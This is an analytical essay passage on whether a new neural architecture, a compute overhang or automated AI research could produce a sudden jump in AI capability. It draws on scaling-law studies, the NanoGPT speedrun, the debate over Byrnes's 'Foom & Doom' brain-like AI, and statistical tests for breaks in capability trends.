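Go is the exception to these smooth trends. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five years, which put it 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and favorable test conditions, he lowered this to about ten. Few people had worked on Go programs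 before DeepMind did, whereas many well-funded companies now compete to improve language models. A jump of that size in language models would therefore probably have to come from a kind of design that almost none of these companies were developing.

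## Why existing compute could make the next breakthrough abrupt

If developers found a neglected design of that kind now, they could run it on vastly more hardware than the transformer's inventors had. Existing computing capacity that a new method could use immediately is called a compute overhang, and it was very small when the transformer was invented.

### What the transformer had to wait for

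Vaswani and colleagues trained every model in the transformer paper on one machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that this took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total and that the machine could perform at most 85 trillion operations per second. Even at that speed, the machine would have needed about 116 years to train GPT-3 and about 190,000 years to train Grok 4.

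Suppose a developer now has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. This cluster could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about five months, and one as large as GPT-3's in about two hours. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took as much computation as this cluster does in one second.

The estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date has also risen, from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

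The overhang argument combines these facts with two assumptions about the new design:

1. Somebody finds a much more efficient design in fairly small experiments.
2. Several companies already have the chips, electricity and staff to train it at frontier scale.
3. At least one of them switches, and the design works at that scale within a few attempts.
4. The first large model therefore gets the design's full benefit, which would otherwise have arrived over years as clusters grew.

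The second step is the easiest to accept. The chips are spread across many organizations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

But current models already benefit from this compute. A new design moved onto the same chips would only match them in compute, so any lead has to come from its compute-equivalent gain. The overhang affects how soon that gain arrives and, for some designs, how large it is.

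### The same gain in 2017 and now

The table converts the gains of two hypothetical designs into months of ordinary progress, using effective compute growth of 11× a year around 2017 and 50× a year now. The first design has a constant gain of 10×, while the second has a gain that grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain at 77× at 2017 levels of compute, and extending their fitted curves to Grok 4's training compute gives about 7,000×.

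| Design | At 2017 compute | At Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain | 10×, or 12 months | 10×, or 7 months |
| Gain that grows with compute | 77×, or 22 months | 7,000×, or 27 months |

A gain of a given size equals fewer months of progress now than in 2017, because everything else is improving faster. The second design's gain is about 90 times larger than in 2017, but it equals only five more months of progress. Because the current growth rate is uncertain, the 27 months could be anywhere from 19 to 46.

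The timing changes more. Developers who adopt such a design early gain the extra factor of 90 gradually as they build larger clusters. If they had kept scaling LSTMs until now and then discovered the transformer, they would have gained all of it in one model. This is only an illustration, because the curves come from tiny models and the extrapolation covers more than nine orders of magnitude.

Forethought makes the same point with the example of a method that would give a 3× gain if somebody found it today and perhaps 100× if they found it much later. If the gain grew with compute as fast as the transformer's did, it would take almost eight years to rise from 3× to 100× at the recent growth rate of training compute. But the method would also become easier to notice as its gain grew, which limits how long a large gain is likely to stay hidden.

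### Alexander's argument

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the view that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning an advance as fundamental as the transformer or deep learning. He thinks the next one could arrive within a few years and wouldn't have to take five years to lead to a successful product, as the transformer did, because most of that time went on scaling up and "we've already scaled up". If somebody invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute for a model the size of a human brain.

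The claim about the five years is a little too strong. Alexander's list of landmark discoveries includes the post-training behind chatbots, which he dates to 2022. A new design might need its own post-training methods, and more chips would only partly speed up their development.

He is also mainly arguing that progress wouldn't be delayed for long, and he doesn't predict a jump. He expects companies to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as language models keep improving with more compute. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would then continue from the same level at the same rate.

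Capability would rise above the trend only if the new method were far better than language models when a company scaled it up. This is possible under Alexander's account of the incentives, because if companies ignore other methods as long as language models keep improving, one of those methods could become much better than its small-scale results suggest.

### Getting a new design to work at scale

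A company that switched would still have to learn how to train the new design. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers took many years to work out how best to scale transformers, and that another architecture might need a similar effort.

Mistakes in the training recipe can waste much more compute as training runs grow. The scaling rule that the Chinchilla work replaced cut compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, but by Gundlach and colleagues' formula it would cut efficiency by a factor of about 270 at Grok 4's budget. A similar mistake could wipe out a new architecture's entire advantage in its first large run. But companies can now look for such mistakes much faster, since each GPT-3-sized test would take only two hours on the cluster described above.

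The software would also need work, which could make an ordinary gain gradual but would hardly slow down an enormous one. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that a hasty early implementation could be 20 times less efficient than the hardware allows, and still three times less efficient many months later. A design with a tenfold gain would then start out half as efficient as a well-optimised transformer and take those months to reach an advantage of about 3.3×. The 7,000× design would be 350 times as efficient from the start.

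Byrnes also notes that chips have probably become better suited to transformers since 2019. A design that relied on very different operations might leave much of an existing cluster unused until chipmakers adapted, which would shrink the overhang.

The compute needed for experiments seems to be a weaker obstacle. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and a quarter needed almost none. But his figures cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced the innovations, so they leave out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale.

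Barnett found that the compute requirement had grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. If that continued, the median requirement would reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which the 100,000-chip cluster could perform in seven hours. A small team could therefore still find a promising design, but it would probably need a large company to test whether the design works at the frontier.

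### Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Byrnes (2025) goes much further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that language models will never reach AGI, but that a different learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, eventually will. He thinks this algorithm could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans in essentially every field, within zero to two years, even without the AI improving itself.

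Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Like Yudkowsky, he also points to how few changes evolution made between chimpanzees and humans.

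The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but it's weaker evidence that language models lack the essential ingredient. One commenter on Byrnes's essay cited Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so neither view is easy to test.

Byrnes argues that the AI industry, though large and well funded, may have missed a much better algorithm. He accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money can be made, but offers a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and suggests that a hard problem may still have a simple answer.

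That example has become less convincing. Alpöge's proof is extremely long, although some of the length may come from detail that proof-checking programs require. Claude also helped find the proof, whereas Byrnes expected language models to be little more than a useful tool in the search for the next paradigm.

### How much compute it would need

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could learn to human level with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022, or 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the comparison. He thinks a single gaming chip might be enough, but that researchers would more likely use something like ten H100s. Those could do the work in about three weeks at full speed, while the 100,000-chip cluster would take eight minutes.

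Other estimates are higher. One commenter estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 in 2025 and is close to what GPT-3's training used. Another commenter argued that present chips are bad at imitating the brain's many long-distance connections, so matching one brain could take 5,000 chips. The commenter got that number from a conversation with OpenAI's o3 and had not checked it.

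Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects the first successful version to be inefficient and to need a very large cluster. He thinks somebody will use such a cluster to train an AI that automates much of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

The size of the overhang depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If the first useful version ran on ten chips, its developers could move it to 100,000 and give it 10,000 times as much compute. If it already needed all 100,000, they would have little compute left to add, and further progress would depend on better algorithms and new chips.

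### How quickly it would improve

Byrnes estimates that getting from a brain-like AI that does anything impressive to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

Language models gain a lot of ability early by imitating human text, but Byrnes thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like AI would instead have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching human level that way is hard, but continuing past it should take little extra research. Developers could also add neurons, speed the AI up and run many copies that share what they learn. If a detail of the algorithm were missing, they could look for it in the roughly 100,000 existing papers about the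 brain.

Greenblatt replies that the core of a language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet developing it took many years. He also uses the Go programs as evidence against an instant leap. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimates that ten times as much compute improves a program by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength. Going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI that matches top human experts more generally, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations, which would raise the requirement to almost 40,000 times as much compute.

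If the overhang is large, developers might be able to supply even these amounts quickly. Developers who started with ten chips could increase their compute 300-fold by moving to 3,000. Developers who started with the full cluster would need between ten months and almost three years at the recent growth rate of effective compute.

### Whether weaker versions would come first

Christiano's general argument also applies here, because weaker versions of a profitable technology should attract investment before the full version exists. One commenter on the essay supported this by arguing that evolution keeps only changes that are useful by themselves, so the brain's algorithm might combine, say, 20 separate innovations. Engineers who had found half of them would then already have a useful AI. Another commenter replied that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing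 that works until they add the last piece.

Byrnes agrees that weaker versions would exist, but they would have to compete with language models, which can already do a great deal. Few people would pay for them, or even notice them, until they could do something language models couldn't, and by then most of the work would be finished.

Greenblatt expects developers to combine early versions of a new architecture with language models, so that the gains merge into the existing trend. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because he thinks imitation would get in the way of real understanding. He argues that someone who automatically repeated whatever other people said would have less reason to ask what they meant. Greenblatt replies that humans do learn from imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use human text.

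The history of blended architectures supports Greenblatt's view. But developers were blending individual components, and a completely different learning algorithm may be harder to combine with a language model.

Byrnes later drew the opposite lesson from language models. If improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 add up to only about 10×, researchers came close to the limit of the transformer soon after they started using it. They might do the same with the next paradigm, though Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence.

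### Continual learning

The brain also keeps learning throughout life. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, so it can use new information in its context but doesn't permanently learn from its work. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to keep learning as a person does. It could teach itself industrial design or how to control an unfamiliar robot, without a separate development project for each job. Its abilities could therefore spread through the economy quickly and keep growing after its developers had finished training it.

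Critics think language models may gain the ability to learn continually first, and more gradually. Byrnes believes post-training cannot turn a language model into a true continual learner. A commenter on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten saw no clear reason for this and thought the obstacles were mostly practical. Each customer would need a separate copy of the model, and the copy would lose what it had learned whenever the developer released a new version.

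Another Astral Codex Ten reader described a continual learner that learns 100 times more slowly than a human. A person might need to see a task 5 or 10 times, but this AI would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations, so hardly anyone would use it. That supports Byrnes's view that weaker versions would find few customers. Its developers could still watch the number of demonstrations fall, so they would have some warning even if the public had none.

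### What would count against each premise

Alexander's argument against a long delay depends only on companies being able to scale up a new method quickly. A sudden jump in capability would also require the method to be much better than language models by the time they had scaled it up.

How sudden the jump would be in Byrnes's scenario depends mostly on how much research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. If little research remained, progress could be abrupt even if the AI needed a frontier-scale cluster, although only a few companies could then build it. If a lot remained, low compute requirements would let many more people work on it but would not by themselves make progress sudden.

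| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Language models lack something essential | A language model founds a company and builds it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which Byrnes uses as an example of what they cannot do |
| Companies could scale up a new design within months | A design clearly beats transformers in small tests but needs years of further work before a frontier model can use it |
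| A brain-like AI would need little compute | The first one to do something that language models cannot needs a frontier-scale cluster |
| Little research separates an impressive version from superintelligence | Brain-like AI stays between ordinary and expert human ability for several years, despite heavy investment |
| Weaker versions would have little effect | Companies profit from early versions, or add parts of the method to language models and get steady gains |

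## Whether the easy architectural improvements have already been found

A new design could cause a jump on existing compute only if it is much better than current designs and well-funded companies have missed it. Competition makes this less likely. Thousands of researchers have looked for improvements to the transformer since 2017. The most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company could save $100 million or more per run with a design that produced equally good models for half the money. If a large gain were easy to find among designs similar to the transformer, somebody would probably have found it by now, so the remaining gains should be small or hard to find.

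If researchers test designs one after another, and each is equally likely to turn out best, the chance that the next design beats all $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$. That is 10% after nine tests and 0.1% after 999. Raising the total number of tests tenfold would produce only about 2.3 new records on average (the natural logarithm of 10). This calculation fails if researchers start testing a different kind of design, or if their tests rank designs wrongly.

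### Retests of published improvements

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), a group mostly from Google, tested how well published improvements held up. They implemented more than 40 modifications in one codebase and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, training every version on the same text with the same settings.

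Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly small changes, such as new activation functions, or changes that added parameters or slowed the model. Others, including mixture-of-experts layers, were first developed in the same codebase, so their success may have depended on details of the code. To rule out mistakes, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. The six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

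Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent with newer ideas and larger models. Their paper, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tests 19 modifications against an unmodified baseline. At 1.2 billion parameters, six scored higher than the baseline on 12 benchmarks by more than random variation would normally explain, six scored lower, and seven made no clear difference.

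With 19 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, two improvements remained. Softpick, which lets attention completely ignore weakly relevant tokens, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. HybridNorm, which changes where the network normalises its numbers, raised it slightly less, and its training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

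The worst failure came from replacing the standard attention formula with the sigmoid function, which lowered the average score by 16 points but raised the loss by only 2.4%. Someone looking only at the loss would have missed it.

Both groups gave every design the same training settings, which favours designs that resemble the standard transformer. Attention residuals, a recent idea from Moonshot AI's Kimi team, let each layer draw selectively on all the earlier ones. They scored six points below the baseline, but they may have needed different settings, or their advantage may not carry over to other models. Neither group trained on passages longer than 1,024 tokens, so a design that helps with long documents would have shown little benefit. QK norm added only half a point, although according to Millidge its real value is keeping very large models stable.

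The retests are good evidence that a published modification rarely helps a standard model much. They are weaker evidence about what the leading companies have found, because those companies publish few of their methods.

### Rankings that change with scale

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The standard transformer improved fastest with scale, though it was not always the best at a given size.

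The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search in 2019, shows that tests on small models can be misleading. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 66.2 against the standard transformer's 65.3 when both had fewer than 100 million parameters. At around 220 million parameters it scored 70.5 against 74.0, and it stayed behind at larger sizes.

Performer, an early design with linear attention, did much worse. Increasing the parameter count from about 220 million to 740 million cut the standard transformer's loss from 1.75 to 1.61, but Performer's only from 2.23 to 2.16. Three years after these 2022 results, Kimi Linear combined a better version of linear attention with standard attention and slightly outperformed a model that used only standard attention. The 2022 results had looked like a good reason to give up on linear attention.

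Researchers have therefore tested some designs without learning how good they could be. That weakens the argument from competition, since a long list of failed ideas may include a few that failed because of their scale or implementation. But none of the nine alternatives that Tay and colleagues tried had a steeper slope than the transformer, and a new architecture would probably need a steeper slope to repeat the transformer's success.

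### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of a search for improvements is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants started with a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and had to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 5% per record on average.

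METR used Claude Code to help classify the records by depth. A shallow record might come from adjusting a setting or installing a newer library, while a deep one comes from a novel idea. Shallow and moderate records together made training 21 times as fast. The twelfth record, for instance, made training 30% faster mainly by adopting a newly released attention library called FlexAttention. All the deeper ideas combined account for the remaining factor of only about 1.5.

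The third record, which introduced Muon, is the only one that METR calls a breakthrough. Muon is an optimiser, so the contest's most important discovery was not an architecture. By METR's figures, the third record can't have contributed more than about 1.5×, although people often remember Muon as the contest's big early gain. Muon is important beyond the contest because it also worked in much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, whose developers later adopted it.

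Architecture still accounts for the largest share of the total speedup, according to Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Gundlach, who led the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, had Claude assign each record to a single category. The architecture category includes changes such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers. None of the records replaced the transformer with another kind of network.

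Original inventions became more common as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an original invention, and most of the others used methods that were already published. After January 2025, a third of the records were inventions, including a new attention mechanism (record 58) and a method that gives the network extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens (record 62).

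So contestants did not run out of deep ideas. But all their inventions together made training only 1.6 times as fast, compared with 6.7 times for imported ideas and 3.0 times for adapted ones. This is roughly what we would expect from the competition argument. Much of the 31-fold speedup came from catching up with earlier research. Gundlach finds that the speedup is consistent with efficiency gains of about 1.6 times a year if it is spread over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019.

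The contest is a poor test of designs whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach found no clear example of such a design among the records, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. The public record also omits failed attempts.

A long contest also becomes harder for a new architecture to win. Even in very small models, transformers needed only about an eighth as much compute as LSTMs to reach the same loss. A new kind of network with a similar advantage, entered in May 2024, would have finished in under six minutes and won easily. In March 2026 the same network would have lost to a transformer that finished in 1.43 minutes, unless it could also use most of the other contestants' improvements. Frontier developers have tuned their transformers far more than the contestants have, so they could reject a better design for a long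 time.

### A crowded field and its hardware

Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer, thinks the field has searched too narrowly. He is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a Japanese company that announced a long-term research group in September 2026. Sakana AI (2026) argues that current methods work so well that researchers keep adjusting them, and that this has reduced the freedom that made the transformer possible. A better method may look worse than current ones at first. Neural networks, for example, existed for decades before they began to beat other methods across many fields in the 2010s.

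Hardware narrows the search further. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The transformer is a plausible example, since it makes full use of parallel chips and an LSTM doesn't. Sparse networks show the same problem today. They activate only some of their neurons at a time, as the brain does, but current chips work best when a whole network computes at once. Sakana AI worked with Nvidia on new software to make these networks run faster on ordinary chips.

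Researchers may have missed a good design because it runs badly on current chips, but such a design is also less likely to cause a sudden jump, because it has a smaller overhang on those chips. An overhang would matter only if people had overlooked the design for some other reason, such as fashion or a bad early implementation.

Some critics argue that transformers also have proved limits, several of which Dubach cites in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. One proof shows that, unless a conjecture in complexity theory is false, the computation needed for exact attention must grow with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. Another shows that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes state falsehoods.

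These results give less reason to expect a successor than Dubach suggests. The theorem about falsehoods applies to any calibrated language model, so a new architecture wouldn't escape it. Dubach also cites a proof that for some tasks, every alternative that uses less compute than attention has a fundamental gap, which counts against a full replacement and in favour of hybrids. GPT-4's score of 59% on three-digit multiplication, another supposed limit, measures one old model and doesn't limit what later transformers can do. A limit on the transformer creates room for a jump only if another design can avoid it without losing something equally valuable.

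### Bets on a successor

Dubach quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is another architecture to find that is "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Altman knows much more than outsiders about OpenAI's research, but he gives no evidence or date in the quotation. The size of the gain he means is also unclear, because the transformer's gain was around 10× according to the historical records, but thousands if the curves from small experiments are extended to current compute.

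Several researchers have acted on similar beliefs. Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who led pretraining for Google's Gemini, both left to work on the next architecture. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes Tworek as a former "maximalist" about reinforcement learning who now thinks it has not led to AGI. Another company, Pathway, wants to build models that reason internally instead of in words and learn from experience, as its chief executive Zuzanna Stamirowska told Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*

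The departure of such senior people suggests that some insiders expect large gains elsewhere. But founders need a bold claim to attract money and staff, and neither venture has given measurements comparable to a transformer's scaling curve.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published results for a design called Mobius. In a standard transformer, each layer stores its own knowledge, so the model can use a fact only when its computation reaches the layer that stores it. Mobius moves this knowledge into one pool that every layer can use. According to 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), a Mobius model with 7 billion parameters matched a transformer's MMLU score with 60% of the training data. A version with 35 billion parameters, which the laboratory made by further training an existing model, completed tasks almost four times as efficiently without losing accuracy.

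If both designs need the same compute per token, using 60% of the data is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7×. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, that is roughly seven weeks of progress. The faster answers could matter more to users because they cut the cost of every task. These are good results for one change, but they are far smaller than the advance the transformer brought, and nobody outside the laboratory has shown how the advantage changes with scale.

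### Automated search

AI could make the search much wider. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete more than 12 million speedrun-length training runs a day, ignoring setup time, but only about 11 runs as large as GPT-3's. Small tests therefore use almost none of a large company's compute, and the hard parts are having good ideas and finding out which of them work at scale.

The documented gains so far are modest. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a 630-line program that lets an AI agent change training code, run a five-minute experiment and check the result. Karpathy tried it on a small model that he had already tuned carefully. Dubach reports that the agent found about 20 improvements that also worked in larger models and together cut training time by 11%. That is a 1.12× speedup, or about 0.6% per improvement.

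Four of the speedrun records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rates all four as shallow or moderate, but considers this weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because many recent human records were similar. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem that human contestants had missed for months.

Nobody knows how many failed attempts or how much human guidance lay behind these results. METR noted in July 2026 that public reports are biased towards successes, which makes AI's contribution hard to measure. It also proposed comparing how much agents and people cost to make the same amount of progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the agents' early speedrun results underwhelming but adds that the newest models could change this.

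More ambitious experiments let the agent alter a network during the network's training. In doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), an agent examines what a network is failing to learn, writes a short program that might help, and inserts it as a new layer. Ordinary training then determines how much the network relies on that layer. The company tried this on a transformer learning classical algorithms such as sorting. The transformer handled the input sizes in its training data but often failed on sizes in between, even after twice as much training. The new layers raised its accuracy on those in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

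In another test, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent and modified itself, raising its score on two mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%. This is early evidence that an agent can find designs that people would be unlikely to write. But classical algorithms suit inserted programs unusually well, and most of what a language model learns can't be written as a short exact rule. The experiments also don't show whether the gains would also occur in a frontier model.

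Trying a different design at larger scale is becoming cheaper too. *Can we change an AI model's architecture without retraining it from scratch?* (Zancato, 2026) describes an Amazon method that reuses a trained transformer's parameters in a more efficient architecture. The conversion costs less than 1% of the original training, and the new model can produce text up to twice as fast. This helps most with designs close enough to the transformer to reuse its parameters, so it could speed up the search among similar designs without doing much for a completely different kind of network.

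In the post that published OpenAI's losses, Jakub Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has already contributed to insights about pretraining. It also gives OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

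Mathematics may be easier to automate than architecture research. A computer can check a proof in full, so an AI can try many approaches and know when one has worked. Small experiments don't give the same certainty about an architecture, as the Evolved Transformer showed. Automated researchers could fit scaling curves at several sizes for every promising idea, which people rarely have time to do, but the automated researchers would still have to wait for large runs to find out whether training becomes unstable.

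Much of the acceleration might also come from outside architecture. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error.

If many advances did come in quick succession, they would probably produce a trend break rather than a jump. Testing more designs of a similar kind would do little to produce a single very large advance, since in the simple model of search even ten times as many tests would yield only two or three new records. Automation would make a jump more likely mainly by letting researchers explore unfashionable designs and tune each one properly before comparing it with the transformer.

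### The Rush–Frankle wager

A public bet will soon partly test whether the search for better architectures has displaced the transformer. The researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the best results in most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Traders in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market on the same proposition, have put the chance at 64%. One trader stopped betting against the transformer after concluding that researchers would mostly give up architecture search and work on reinforcement learning instead.

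With less than four weeks left, the transformer seems very likely to win. Dubach cites a survey of the ten best models on every major benchmark, which found that all of them were transformers. A win would show that no other architecture had replaced the transformer, but it wouldn't be strong evidence against a sudden jump in capability, because a modified transformer could also cause one.

The main uncertainty is what "Transformer-like" means. Qwen3.5, for example, uses linear attention in most of its layers, but most people would probably still call it a transformer. The judges will also have to decide without knowing exactly how the best closed models work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full designs.

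## How to tell whether architecture caused a break in a trend

The leading American developers keep their designs secret, so outsiders often have to infer a breakthrough from its effects. When a measure of progress starts improving faster, people tend to credit whatever invention appeared around then. Statistics can help establish that the trend changed, but finding out why usually takes information that only the developer has.

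### One line or two

The simplest test compares how well the data fit a straight line and a bent one, made of two segments that meet on the date of the break. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its level and its slope, and a bent line adds a second slope and the date. With these extra numbers, the bent line always fits at least as well, so a fair test has to penalise it for them.

A common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion:

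$$\text{BIC} = n\,\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\,\ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points, $k$ is the number of adjustable numbers, and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The line with the lower BIC is the better choice. With 50 points, the bent line has the lower BIC if its RSS is about 15% lower than the straight line's. With 13 points its RSS must be a third lower, and with five almost half. With five points, even that is weak evidence of a break, because a bent line has four adjustable numbers and can pass close to almost any five points.

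The estimate of the new slope depends mostly on scores from after the break, and at first there are few of them. Suppose each score has a random error of about 1.5 points. Three releases spread over six months would give the new slope a standard error of 4.2 points a year, about half the difference between the ECI's old rate of 6 points a year and its later rate of 14. Seven releases over 18 months would reduce the standard error to 1.1 points a year.

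A stricter test is to fit each curve to the early data and check how well it predicts the later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fits each curve to the data up to a cutoff, measures the error over the next six months, then adds one more data point and repeats. It then leaves out individual points to see whether the ranking of the curves changes.

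The choice of models also affects the result. If a company starts releasing models twice as often, a series of record scores can appear to speed up even when underlying progress hasn't. Epoch AI therefore also filled in the days between releases by interpolation.

Fitting different curves to the same measure can lead to opposite conclusions. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February and found that growth had already passed its steepest point. Two months later, Epoch AI analysed the logarithm of the time horizon and found that progress had accelerated. Epoch AI's result is better supported, because Epoch AI tested its curves on later data and found a similar acceleration in other measures.

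### Reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI studied four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It found strong evidence of acceleration in all except WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted best. For the others, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data don't firmly establish a sudden break.

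Sorting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning builds a suspected cause into the analysis. The good fit shows that the groups differ, but they differ in several ways. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning in post-training and having models write out their reasoning and use more computation when answering.

WeirdML, the exception, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like that. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore reward correct ones. This pattern fits a change in training method better than a change in architecture, which would probably have improved results more evenly across tasks. But WeirdML had only about a year of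 data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a break there.

Pairs of models with the same architecture provide better evidence. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months. Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model on the same day in July 2025. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the ordinary version scored 139.0. In both pairs, the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap.

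These pairs are close to a controlled experiment, and they show that post-training can produce a gain of about the size seen in 2024 without a change in architecture. The same explanation fits OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference in their capability to reinforcement learning.

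### Two companies, two breaks

The overall record combines several companies, which can hide what happened at each one. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist separates them in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. By this account, the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. The two accelerations were therefore one break in each company's trend rather than two doublings of the whole industry's speed.

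Epoch AI's scores broadly support this. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 12.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), and about 22 points a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). However, much of the increase in the rate depends on Fable 5. If the second period ends with Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, the rate is only 16 points a year.

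Many people attribute Anthropic's later break to coding agents that help with AI research. Nobody had suggested this for OpenAI's break in 2024, when agents were too weak to help much. nostalgebraist asks why two breaks of similar size need different causes, and suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

The introduction of reasoning models is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the change in Anthropic's trend. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the trend changed. The important change would therefore have to be in the amount of reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't see.

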